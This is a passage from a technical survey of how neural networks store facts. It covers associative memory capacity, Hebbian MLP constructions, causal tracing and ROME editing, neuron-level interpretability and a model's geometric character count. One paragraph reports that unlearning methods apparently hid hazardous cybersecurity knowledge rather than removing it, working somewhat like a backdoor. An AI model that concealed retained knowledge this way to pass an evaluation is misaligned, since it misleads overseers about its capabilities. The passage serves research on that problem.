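
The memory links keys to values, and both are vectors. For each fact it multiplies every entry of the value $v_i$ by every entry of the key $k_i$, which gives a grid of numbers, and then it adds the grids together:

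$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Looking up a key $x$ means multiplying it by $W$:

$$Wx = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot x)$$

The output is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and $x$. If the keys have length 1 and are all perpendicular, every term except the matching one is zero and retrieval is exact, but $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ perpendicular keys.

Suppose a two-dimensional memory has to hold three capitals. The keys are $(1, 0)$ for France, $(0, 1)$ for Japan and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Kenya. The values are three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for Paris, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for Tokyo and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for Nairobi. The formula gives

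$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.9 \\ -0.52 & 0.17 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key for France overlaps with the key for Kenya by 0.6, so looking up France returns Paris plus 0.6 times Nairobi. This interference between facts is called cross-talk. The result, $(0.7, -0.52)$, is not the vector of any city. To get an answer, we take the dot product of the result with each city's vector and pick the city with the highest score, much as a language model picks a token.

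| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | **0.7** | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Japan | −0.9 | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| Kenya | −0.3 | 0 | **0.3** |

All three answers are right, although three of the four weights combine numbers from two facts. The decoding margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, is 0.6 for France but only 0.3 for Japan and Kenya, whose keys overlap by 0.8.

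### The price of beating every competitor

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random keys and values, a $d \times d$ memory can hold a number of facts roughly proportional to its $d^2$ weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof requires every key to have its own value. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, then found the exact limit for very large memories. Storing $N$ facts requires

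$$d^2 \approx 2N \ln N$$

and below that no choice of weights works.

A rough calculation gives the same formula. The right answer scores about 1. Cross-talk makes each wrong answer's score vary randomly around zero, with a typical size of $\sqrt{N}/d$. The largest of $N$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ times the typical size, and it reaches 1 when $d^2 = 2N\ln N$. The logarithm appears because the right answer must outscore the highest-scoring wrong answer rather than a typical one.

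The plain sum of grids needs $8N \ln N$ weights, four times the minimum, because cross-talk also disturbs the right answers' scores. With that many weights, the lowest right scores fall to about 0.5, roughly level with the highest wrong scores. Barnfield and colleagues close this fourfold gap in weights by reserving a small part of each vector. The plain sum stores all the facts in the rest of the vector, and the reserved part corrects the few that would otherwise fail.

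With 1,000 dimensions, and therefore a million weights, these formulas give about 13,000 facts for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best possible memory, compared with 1,000 for perpendicular keys. The formulas are only approximate at this size. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) trained memories with far fewer dimensions and found that they stored more facts than the limiting formula predicts.

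Each fact selects one of $N$ values, so it carries $\log_2 N$ bits. The limit is therefore 0.72 bits per weight, and the plain sum achieves 0.18. Trained transformers reach 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so a single linear layer with fixed random keys can explain at most part of their capacity.

### Squaring the overlaps

A linear memory can store more facts only if its vectors have more dimensions, which in a transformer means widening the whole residual stream. An MLP layer can instead grow by adding neurons. Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with $m$ neurons can store a number of facts proportional to $md$, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction uses the neurons to raise the overlaps between keys to a higher power, which keeps a key's overlap with itself at 1 and shrinks smaller overlaps.

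Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, do this with a much simpler formula:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. $A$ and $G$ are random, so each neuron measures $x$ along two random directions and multiplies the two readings. The output weights are the same sum as before, with the neurons' activations in place of the key:

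$$B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top$$

Looking up $x$ then returns a sum of the values $v_i$, each weighted in proportion to $K(k_i, x) = \phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(x)$. With suitable scaling, the average of $K(k_i, x)$ over the random choice of $A$ and $G$ is $(k_i \cdot x)^2$, and adding neurons brings $K(k_i, x)$ closer to this average. Memories of this kind are called Hebbian, after Donald Hebb's proposal that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

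In the example of the capitals, a layer with enough neurons turns the overlap of 0.8 between Japan and Kenya into 0.64. To see the effect on the answers, Garcia and colleagues split the margin of fact $i$ over a wrong value $v_j$ into two parts:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i\; K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t\; K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

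For Kenya, with Tokyo as the wrong answer, the signal is 1.5. The fact about Japan contributes cross-talk of −1.5 times the overlap, and the fact about France contributes nothing, because the vector for Paris is equally far from those for Nairobi and Tokyo. The margin is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 in the linear memory and 1.5 − 0.96 = 0.54 with squared overlaps.

### Counting the weights a set of facts needs

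Garcia and colleagues count a set of facts as stored if the network gives the right value the highest score for every key, so even the smallest margin is positive. They ask how many weights any network would need to be able to store whichever set of $F$ facts it is given.

The argument counts bits, like Adler and Shavit's argument about computing features. If each of $F$ keys can have any of $F$ values, there are $F^F$ possible sets of facts. A network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has only $2^{bW}$ possible settings, so

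$$bW \geq F \log_2 F$$

For 10,000 facts, this comes to about 133,000 bits, which requires at least 16,600 8-bit weights. In general, $W$ weights can hold at most on the order of $W/\log W$ facts.

The Hebbian MLP reaches that order. With random keys and values, its smallest margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. Each part of the fraction has a simple origin. The random neurons measure the overlap between two keys with an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, two random values overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the cross-talk from $F$ facts adds up like random steps, in proportion to $\sqrt{F}$. The logarithm again comes from the luckiest competitor. The margin is positive once $md$ exceeds a constant times $F \log F$, and the number of weights is proportional to $md$.

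The claim of optimality needs a small qualification, because the lower bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight, while the construction's guarantee counts weights of unlimited precision. With limited precision, the total number of bits in Garcia and colleagues' proof is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for their MLP fell short of the optimal order by a factor of $\log^{11} F$, which is about 40 billion for 10,000 facts. This gap reflects the looseness of the proof more than the network's actual efficiency. In experiments, their MLP needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best version to store the same facts. That version fits $A$ and $G$ to the particular keys and values by least squares, still without gradient descent, instead of choosing them at random. The measured saving therefore applies to a slightly different network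 from the one in Garcia and colleagues' proof.

### Noisy keys and crowded keys

Inside a transformer, the key an MLP receives always contains some noise. In "What is the capital of France?", for example, attention has to copy information about "France" from an earlier position, and it also copies a little from the other words.

Suppose that in the linear memory of three capitals, attention passes on $(0.2, 0.9)$ instead of Kenya's key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Tokyo now scores 0.38 and Nairobi 0.29, so the answer is wrong. Moving France's key by the same amount, to $(0.6, 0.1)$, still gives Paris, by 0.33 to 0.09, because France started with twice the margin.

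Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that contained one key among meaningless tokens. They trained an attention layer to pick out the key, froze it, and attached MLPs of various widths that they had trained separately on 2,048 facts. The MLPs answered every clean key correctly as soon as the smallest margin was above zero, but the combined transformer became accurate only when the margin was well above zero. The error in the keys also grew with the number of meaningless tokens. Garcia and colleagues proved that a transformer block can still store facts at the optimal rate, as long as this error stays below a limit that rises with the margin.

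*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a different kind of MLP, which maps each key to a compressed version of its value and then expands it. This MLP needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. But the paper reports a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use them. A need for spare margin would also explain this trade-off, because packing more facts into the same weights adds cross-talk, which leaves less margin to absorb noise.

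Real keys are also less evenly spread than random ones. Japan and Kenya had small margins because their keys were close together, and values that are close together cause similar trouble. It is worse still if the facts with similar keys are also the ones with easily confused values. Garcia and colleagues give each of these three effects a penalty, here $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and also measure the strength of the signal, $s$. The number of weights becomes

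$$W \propto \frac{(p_1 p_2 p_3)^2}{s^2}\; F \log F$$

so doubling any one penalty quadruples the weights needed. Part of the crowding can be undone by rescaling the neurons' activations so that no direction dominates. With this correction, the construction also worked on keys and values taken from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The number of weights needed still grew roughly as $F \log F$, for sets of 512 to 16,384 facts.

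Within a transformer, the MLP by Nichani and colleagues needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best version. For this comparison, the researchers trained the attention layer around one MLP, then swapped in another MLP that stored different facts, and the transformer had to give the new answers. The swap prevents the attention layer from storing some of the facts itself. When the researchers tested only on the original facts, most of the transformers appeared to store 2 to 8 times as many facts. To pass the swap test, the transformer needed an unusual design, with no residual connection around attention and two of attention's weight matrices fixed.

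### Changing facts by replacing the layer

If a transformer looks up facts in a separate MLP, one can change those facts by replacing the MLP with a newly built one. Garcia and colleagues tried this with a one-layer transformer that had learned 16,384 book-author pairs. They assigned new authors to up to 10% of the books, built an MLP for the complete revised list, and left the rest of the transformer unchanged.

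Their score combines accuracy on the changed facts, on new phrasings of them, and on the facts that should have stayed the same. With 10% of the facts changed, swapping scored 0.999. AlphaEdit, the best of three methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550. Perplexity on the other words in the sentences rose by only 2%.

This test used MLPs trained by gradient descent rather than constructed from the formula. A separate test used constructed MLPs, which had to be twice as wide. Swapping still scored above 0.98 in that test, compared with 0.847 for the best alternative.

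Swapping has a large advantage in this comparison because it starts from a complete list of what the layer should contain. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, whose MLP layers do much more than store facts. Editing such a model requires finding the relevant weights first.

### Recognising names with six neurons

A smaller hand-built network shows how neurons can share facts without any random weights. It checks whether a first name and a last name belong to the same famous athlete. There are eight athletes, and every name has its own input, which is 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise.

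Eight athletes can be numbered with three binary digits, from 000 to 111. The network has two neurons for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. Each neuron adds up the inputs for the first and last names of the four athletes who have its digit, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both names belong to athletes with that digit. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, one for each digit. If Peyton Manning is 101 and Babe Ruth is 100, then "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, because the last digits differ. The network subtracts 2.5 from the number of active neurons, and the output is yes if the result is positive. No neuron stands for a single athlete, and 64 athletes would need only 12 neurons.

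When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the same task, it only partly used this method. A couple of neurons added up evidence for famous full names in roughly the expected way. Others worked in pairs, using a method the researchers had not thought of. The network gave each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, such as +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning, or +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth. A correct full name adds up to 0, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in the pair detects positive sums and the other detects negative sums, and either counts as evidence against the full name.

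Two such neurons can handle any number of athletes, provided that no name appears in two pairs. The counting argument still applies, because the weights from the names to the neurons store the information. A million pairs need a million different numbers, so each of these weights must be precise to about 20 bits. The method also shows only whether a pair is true. Every true pair produces the same sum of 0, so a later layer could not use that sum to look up which sport the athlete plays.

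### What training finds instead

A construction proves that weights can store facts in a certain way, but training may find another. The two can be compared directly in linear memories. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces exactly the plain sum of grids. Giorlandino and colleagues trained linear memories for much longer, on the usual language-model loss, and stored far more facts in them. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, so some are higher than they need to be while others fall below the scores of wrong answers. In the trained memories, nearly all the right answers score just above the highest-scoring wrong ones.

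The training method also affects how many facts are stored, at least early in training. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that some developers use for large language models. After one step, the model trained with Muon had stored far more facts. With more steps, both methods approached the theoretical limit at similar speeds.

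Garcia and colleagues' best MLP construction needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent, or up to 3 times as many inside a transformer. So training finds a more efficient way to store facts, but we can't tell from the construction what it is.

*MLPs are Hebbians* proves that, under a mild condition, any MLP of this form can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory if the overlap between keys is measured in an adjusted way. But the theorem holds for almost any weights, including random ones that store no facts, so despite the paper's title it does not show that training builds a memory like the constructed one. Better evidence would come from a trained MLP's scores on facts it is known to store. If the right answers' scores varied as widely as they do in the plain sum, that would favour the Hebbian account. If they fell in a narrow band just above the strongest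 competitors' scores, that would favour the arrangement that Giorlandino and colleagues found.

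## Tracing where a language model keeps a fact

In a hand-built memory, a formula determines where each fact is stored, but in a trained language model, researchers have to search for a fact by changing parts of the model and checking whether the answer changes. Early searches pointed to the MLP layers and produced a method for rewriting single facts. Later work found that each fact is spread across many neurons, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can interpret the individual pieces.

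### MLP layers as key-value stores

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer has the form of an associative memory. If neuron $i$ reads the residual stream along $k_i$ and writes to it along $v_i$, the layer outputs

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is the layer's non-linear function. Without $f$, this would be Kohonen's sum of stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the input. Geva and colleagues collected the texts that most strongly activated individual neurons and asked people to look for patterns in them. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to shared wording, while those in the upper layers responded more to shared topics.

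This makes each neuron one entry in the memory, but a model that kept one fact per neuron would waste most of its weights. In Pythia 2.8B, a neuron has 5,120 weights, enough to store about 10,000 bits at 2 bits per weight. Storing a birth city from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies takes fewer than 8 bits.

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of key, the pattern of activations across all the thousands of neurons in a layer. The layer's second weight matrix is then a linear memory that turns each pattern into a value, so many facts can share the same weights, as in the hand-built memories.

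### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

To find the layers involved, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They recorded every activation vector in a normal run, where the model answered "Seattle". They then ran the model with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one part of the model to its state in the normal run. A part that makes "Seattle" likely again when restored must carry information about the answer.

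This method is called causal tracing. At the last token of the subject, the MLP layers in the middle of the model restored the answer best. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up facts about the subject, and they tested the idea by rewriting facts there. For a key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$, they changed the second weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top}{u \cdot k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*$$

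Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which keys the layer usually receives, and this choice of $u$ changes the outputs for those keys as little as possible in total. The added matrix is the product of two vectors, like a single term in Kohonen's sum, so the method is called rank-one model editing (ROME).

The edits often worked, which seemed to confirm the tracing until 2023, when Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing located a fact did not predict the layer where editing it worked best. *Factual Association*, a set of notes from Bau's own lab, also says that researchers can change a fact by editing weights away from where tracing locates it.

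Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Suppose the middle layers add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes another layer add 8 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer without changing the weights that supplied "Seattle". A successful edit therefore shows where the answer can be changed, which need not be where the model stores the fact.

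### The route from subject to answer

Cutting the attention connections that let one position read from another shows more clearly how a model retrieves a fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In a prompt about the Space Needle's city, information from the relation ("is in downtown") reached the final position first, and information from the subject followed. By then, early MLP layers had added many attributes of the subject at its last token, and attention extracted the one that completed the prompt.

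The selection does not have to be precise, because several rough contributions can add up to the right answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose outputs add together. Suppose, for example, that one mechanism responds to the Colosseum and adds 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", while another responds to "country" and adds 1.5 to both "Italy" and "France". "Italy" then wins with 3.5, whereas either mechanism alone would have left a tie.

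Attention layers may also store some of the facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that both attention and MLP layers store them. That fits the biography experiments, where models without MLP layers could still learn facts.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Neel Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B retrieves a fact. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

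The overall route was fairly simple:

- The first two attention layers copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the stream there contains roughly the sum of the two name vectors.
- Five early MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons between them, turn this sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport.
- Later attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

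When the team kept only the summed names, the five MLP layers and a linear readout of the sport, accuracy was still 86% on a filtered set of names.

The MLP layers are necessary because a linear function cannot do this lookup. For any linear function $F$ of the summed names,

$$F(\text{Michael Jordan}) + F(\text{Tim Duncan}) = F(\text{Michael Duncan}) + F(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If $F$ is the score for basketball and both real players score highly, at least one of the two invented names must score highly too. The network has to respond to the combination of two names, beyond what each name contributes on its own.

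### Two explanations that failed

The simplest explanation was that single neurons detect such combinations, much as in the hand-built network that checked athletes' names, and then write all the facts the model stores about the athlete into the stream. To save space, each neuron could do this for several athletes, and several neurons could work together on each athlete.

The team tested three consequences of this idea. If each neuron worked directly from the names, the five MLP layers would not need one another's outputs. But replacing the signals between layers with their averages reduced performance significantly, especially for signals from the first of the five.

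Each neuron should also matter about equally for every fact about an athlete. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could state correctly, removed the neurons one at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The only moderately correlated pair was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, possibly because both are years.

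The last test measured where the model combined the two names. For any quantity $q$ in the model, the team calculated

$$q(\text{Michael Jordan}) - q(\text{Michael, other}) - q(\text{other, Jordan}) + q(\text{other, other})$$

averaging over other names. If the names only add up, this is zero. For a neuron that outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, it is 1. Among the neurons that most directly affected the sport, typically only 23% of this excess arose in the neuron's own non-linear function. Most of it was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun combining the names.

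In the other explanation, early layers would scramble each full name into a nearly random vector, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer looked alike. Later layers would look up this vector in a memory, whose keys would overlap very little because of the scrambling. Scrambling uses no information about athletes, so a probe for the sport should perform no better than chance until the lookup begins. Instead, the probe improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do.

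A weaker version of the two-stage account may still be true. The MLP outputs removed 60–70% of the additive relation between names, so some scrambling seems to occur. But this version allows the early layers to both scramble names and store some facts, so it makes few predictions that could prove it wrong.

The team did find one neuron with an understandable role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, however, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader suggested that the response to "goal" might make sense, because the neuron also lowers the model's score for American football, which has no goalkeepers.

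The lookup may have been harder to explain because the task is so small compared with the network. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes under 2,400 bits, while the five MLP layers have about 260 million weights, which are also used for every other kind of text. Many different settings of those weights could produce the same lookup.

### Why an arbitrary fact may have no readable steps

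The Google DeepMind team mostly failed to explain the lookup, and then argued that there may be nothing more to find. They distinguish features that many examples share, such as "this image has a vertical edge", from features of one example, such as "this is LeBron James". An algorithm that follows a general rule can use shared features as intermediate steps. If the facts are arbitrary, no shared feature helps predict the answer, so there is no reason for a network to compute one as an intermediate step.

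Researchers can still describe such a network exactly, but only by listing each neuron's output for every athlete. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for every other athlete. That list is a lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of these tables. Training only has to make the sum favour the right sport for each athlete, so the individual tables don't have to mean anything.

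By contrast, researchers could read cosines and sines from the weights of the network that learned modular addition because it had learned a rule that uses them. By this argument, they would have found no such steps if they had examined the network while it was still memorising.

The argument doesn't rule out every kind of order, though. In the hand-built network that recognised eight athletes, each neuron stood for an arbitrary group of four, but the athletes' binary numbering explained the whole design. The DeepMind team accept that a memorising network could have a similar organising principle. It would be hard to find, since researchers can keep proposing new principles as the old ones fail.

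Many real facts are also less arbitrary than the argument assumes. An athlete who plays for the Lakers plays basketball, so a model that has stored the athlete's team needs no extra bits for the sport. The researchers call such cases memorisation with rules of thumb, and expect them to involve some interpretable steps. Even recalling which sport an athlete plays is not pure memorisation, because a surname alone sometimes gives a clue.

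### Reading what neurons write

In 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. A neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector $w$, so its contribution is easier to describe than the many texts that activate it.

To translate $w$ into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced that July. The method measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the stream at the end of the model. It averages this effect over many positions in many texts, which gives a matrix $J_\ell$. If the rows of $U$ are the output directions of the vocabulary's tokens, then

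$$\text{token scores} = U J_\ell\, w$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the neuron typically makes more likely. Comparing $w$ with the output directions without $J_\ell$ would ignore how later layers change $w$.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron is active both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Its inputs alone make it look like a mixture of unrelated concepts, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it did not mention "John".

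The neuron also shows why the sign of an activation matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$ to the stream. Someone who looked up the tokens for $+w$ would misinterpret the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it possible to compare and add up contributions to a fact from different parts of the model.

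Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable, and that a model recalls them through several paths.

Some of this relatedness is expected, because neurons that strongly affect the answer "John" are likely to include neurons that write "John" or something close to it. In a stricter test, someone would see only the readings of the neurons and try to identify which of several facts with the same answer the model was recalling.

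The readings are also averages, so they may be wrong for a particular prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy measurements from some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activation vectors into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies found that many neurons share a fact and that removing one neuron rarely erases it. They disagree about readability partly because they studied different steps. A neuron that writes "basketball" has a readable output. Explaining why it is active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Smith requires examining its reading weights and the layers before it. The DeepMind team got stuck on this explanation.

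The two studies could both be right. The baseball neuron fits both accounts, since its effect is clear but how it recognises baseball players remains mostly unexplained. A direct check would be to apply the J-lens to the five MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B and see whether the neurons that distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Smith write anything recognisable. If they do, the lookup has more readable steps than the DeepMind team found. If only the last neurons before the answer write something recognisable, Shone and Dunlap's method is better at describing how a model reports a fact than how it finds one.

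Readable steps are more plausible when an answer combines several facts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as going from a city to its state. The state is useful for many questions about many cities, so it is the kind of shared feature that the DeepMind argument allows.

### Side effects of editing a shared memory

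If facts share weights, changing one can change others. In the previous section's two-dimensional memory of three capitals, the key for France overlaps with Kenya's by 0.6 and with Japan's not at all. Suppose someone edits the memory to answer "Tokyo" for France. The simplest rank-one edit uses $u = k_*$, so Kenya's output changes by 0.6 times as much as France's. ROME's choice of $u$, calculated here from the three keys, reduces the total squared change in the outputs for Kenya and Japan from 0.36 to 0.22 of the squared size of the edit.

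| Key | Before | After the simplest edit | After the ROME edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Nairobi |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Tokyo | Tokyo |

The simplest edit breaks one of the other two facts, and the ROME edit breaks both. The ROME edit does less damage in total but spreads it over two facts with small margins.

A real layer is much larger. With 10,000 neurons, two random keys typically overlap by about 0.01, so one edit barely disturbs an unrelated fact. But the disturbances add up, and after 1,000 edits of similar size in random directions, a typical fact has moved by about 0.3 times the size of one edit. Real keys also overlap more than random ones. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that over a long series of edits, models forgot gradually at first and then suddenly collapsed.

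Local edits can also change too little, and *Factual Association* describes cases in which they miss part of what the model has stored. An edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still recommend it to visitors to Paris, because other neurons independently link the tower to Paris.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, in which a certain kind of input switches on different behaviour. Low scores on a test of the forgotten subject are therefore weak evidence that the facts are gone from the weights.

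### Forgetting when new learning overlaps with old

Ordinary training changes shared weights too, and networks that learn one task after another often forget the earlier ones. Superposition might make this worse, because a new feature can disturb any old feature whose direction it overlaps. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features.

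In two of the set-ups, each example started as a list of 50 feature strengths, most of them zero. A fixed random network turned the list into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned it to one of 25 classes. The trained network had to compress the signal into either nine or five numbers and predict the class from them. Tasks arrived one at a time, each with its own set of features, and training mixed in some stored examples from earlier tasks.

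To see how the network represented feature $i$, Wasilewski and colleagues fed it a signal containing only that feature and recorded the compressed vector $w_i$. They then tracked two quantities during training:

$$R_i = \lVert w_i \rVert, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_j \cdot \hat w_i)^2$$

$R_i$ is the feature's strength, and $S_i$ measures how much the other features overlap with its direction $\hat w_i$ ($w_i$ rescaled to length 1). A feature counts as being forgotten while $R_i$ falls. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the change in $R_i$ from $R_i$, $S_i$ and the time since the feature first appeared.

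Sparser features overlapped more, as in the toy models of superposition. Overlap dropped briefly when a new task began and then rose again. Forgetting depended on a feature's strength as well as its overlap. Weak features with heavy overlap lost the most strength, while strong features were fairly stable even when they shared their directions. Some coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects stayed the same.

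The measure of overlap has a drawback, because it depends on the lengths of the other vectors. If every $w_j$ doubled in length and no angle changed, $S_i$ would quadruple. Some of the reported rise in overlap could therefore come from growing vectors. The dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues defined for their toy models avoids this, and in the present notation it is

$$D_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2 + S_i}$$

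With $S_i = 4$, a feature of strength 2 has half a dimension of its own, while a feature of strength 0.5 has only 0.06 of a dimension. The features with the smallest share of a dimension are therefore the most vulnerable.

Rare facts in a language model might be vulnerable for the same reason, if training leaves them with weak representations. The experiment cannot show this, because all its features were equally sparse and no two tasks shared a feature. It also measured each vector's length, not the network's accuracy. A vector can keep its length while turning towards another feature's direction, and the network would then answer wrongly about a feature counted as retained.

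## Geometry as a compact code: a character count and a memorised graph

A network can do little to compress randomly chosen birth cities, but other data has more structure. The numbers from 1 to 150 are ordered, and confusing 42 with 43 usually matters less than confusing 42 with 140. Anthropic researchers found that a language model uses this order to represent a count in a few dimensions. Networks that memorise a graph edge by edge also arrange their vectors geometrically, but this saves no space, and nobody has fully explained why it happens.

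### Counting characters from tokens

Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit. But the model receives tokens, and nothing in the input gives their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, solves this problem. (The study first appeared in October 2025.)

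Researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually broke lines in the right places. In one prompt with a width of 50, the last line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". The word takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

A linear probe on an early layer's residual stream accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream's vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions holding 95% of their variance. A linear probe can recover a number from a curve as well as from a single straight direction, much as you can tell from someone's height how far they have climbed a spiral staircase.

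### Why a line is too short and 150 dimensions are too many

If the counts lay on a straight line starting at zero, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which would remove most of that difference. Giving each count from 1 to 150 its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions to represent one number.

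A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without long vectors. As a simplified example, let $\theta = 2\pi c/150$ for a count $c$, and use the vector

$$v_c = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 5\theta,\ \sin 5\theta)$$

This combines a circle that goes round once with another that goes round five times. If no vector may be longer than 1, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
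|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, as above | 4 | 0.15 |
| One direction per count | 150 | 1.41 |

The faster circle also creates interference. Counts 15 apart have an overlap of −0.10, but counts 30 apart share a point on the faster circle and have an overlap of 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and called it ringing. They showed that ringing appears when 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, are compressed into a few dimensions as faithfully as possible.

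A sparse dictionary, trained by a method related to the sparse autoencoder, describes this curve with ten entries. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at once. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in much the same way, so the division here depends little on dictionary size. But estimating the number of features by counting entries would give ten for a single variable.

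### From the curve to a line break

To notice that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the line's width, which it represents on another curve at the previous line break. Certain attention heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. With a single circle, the attention score would be

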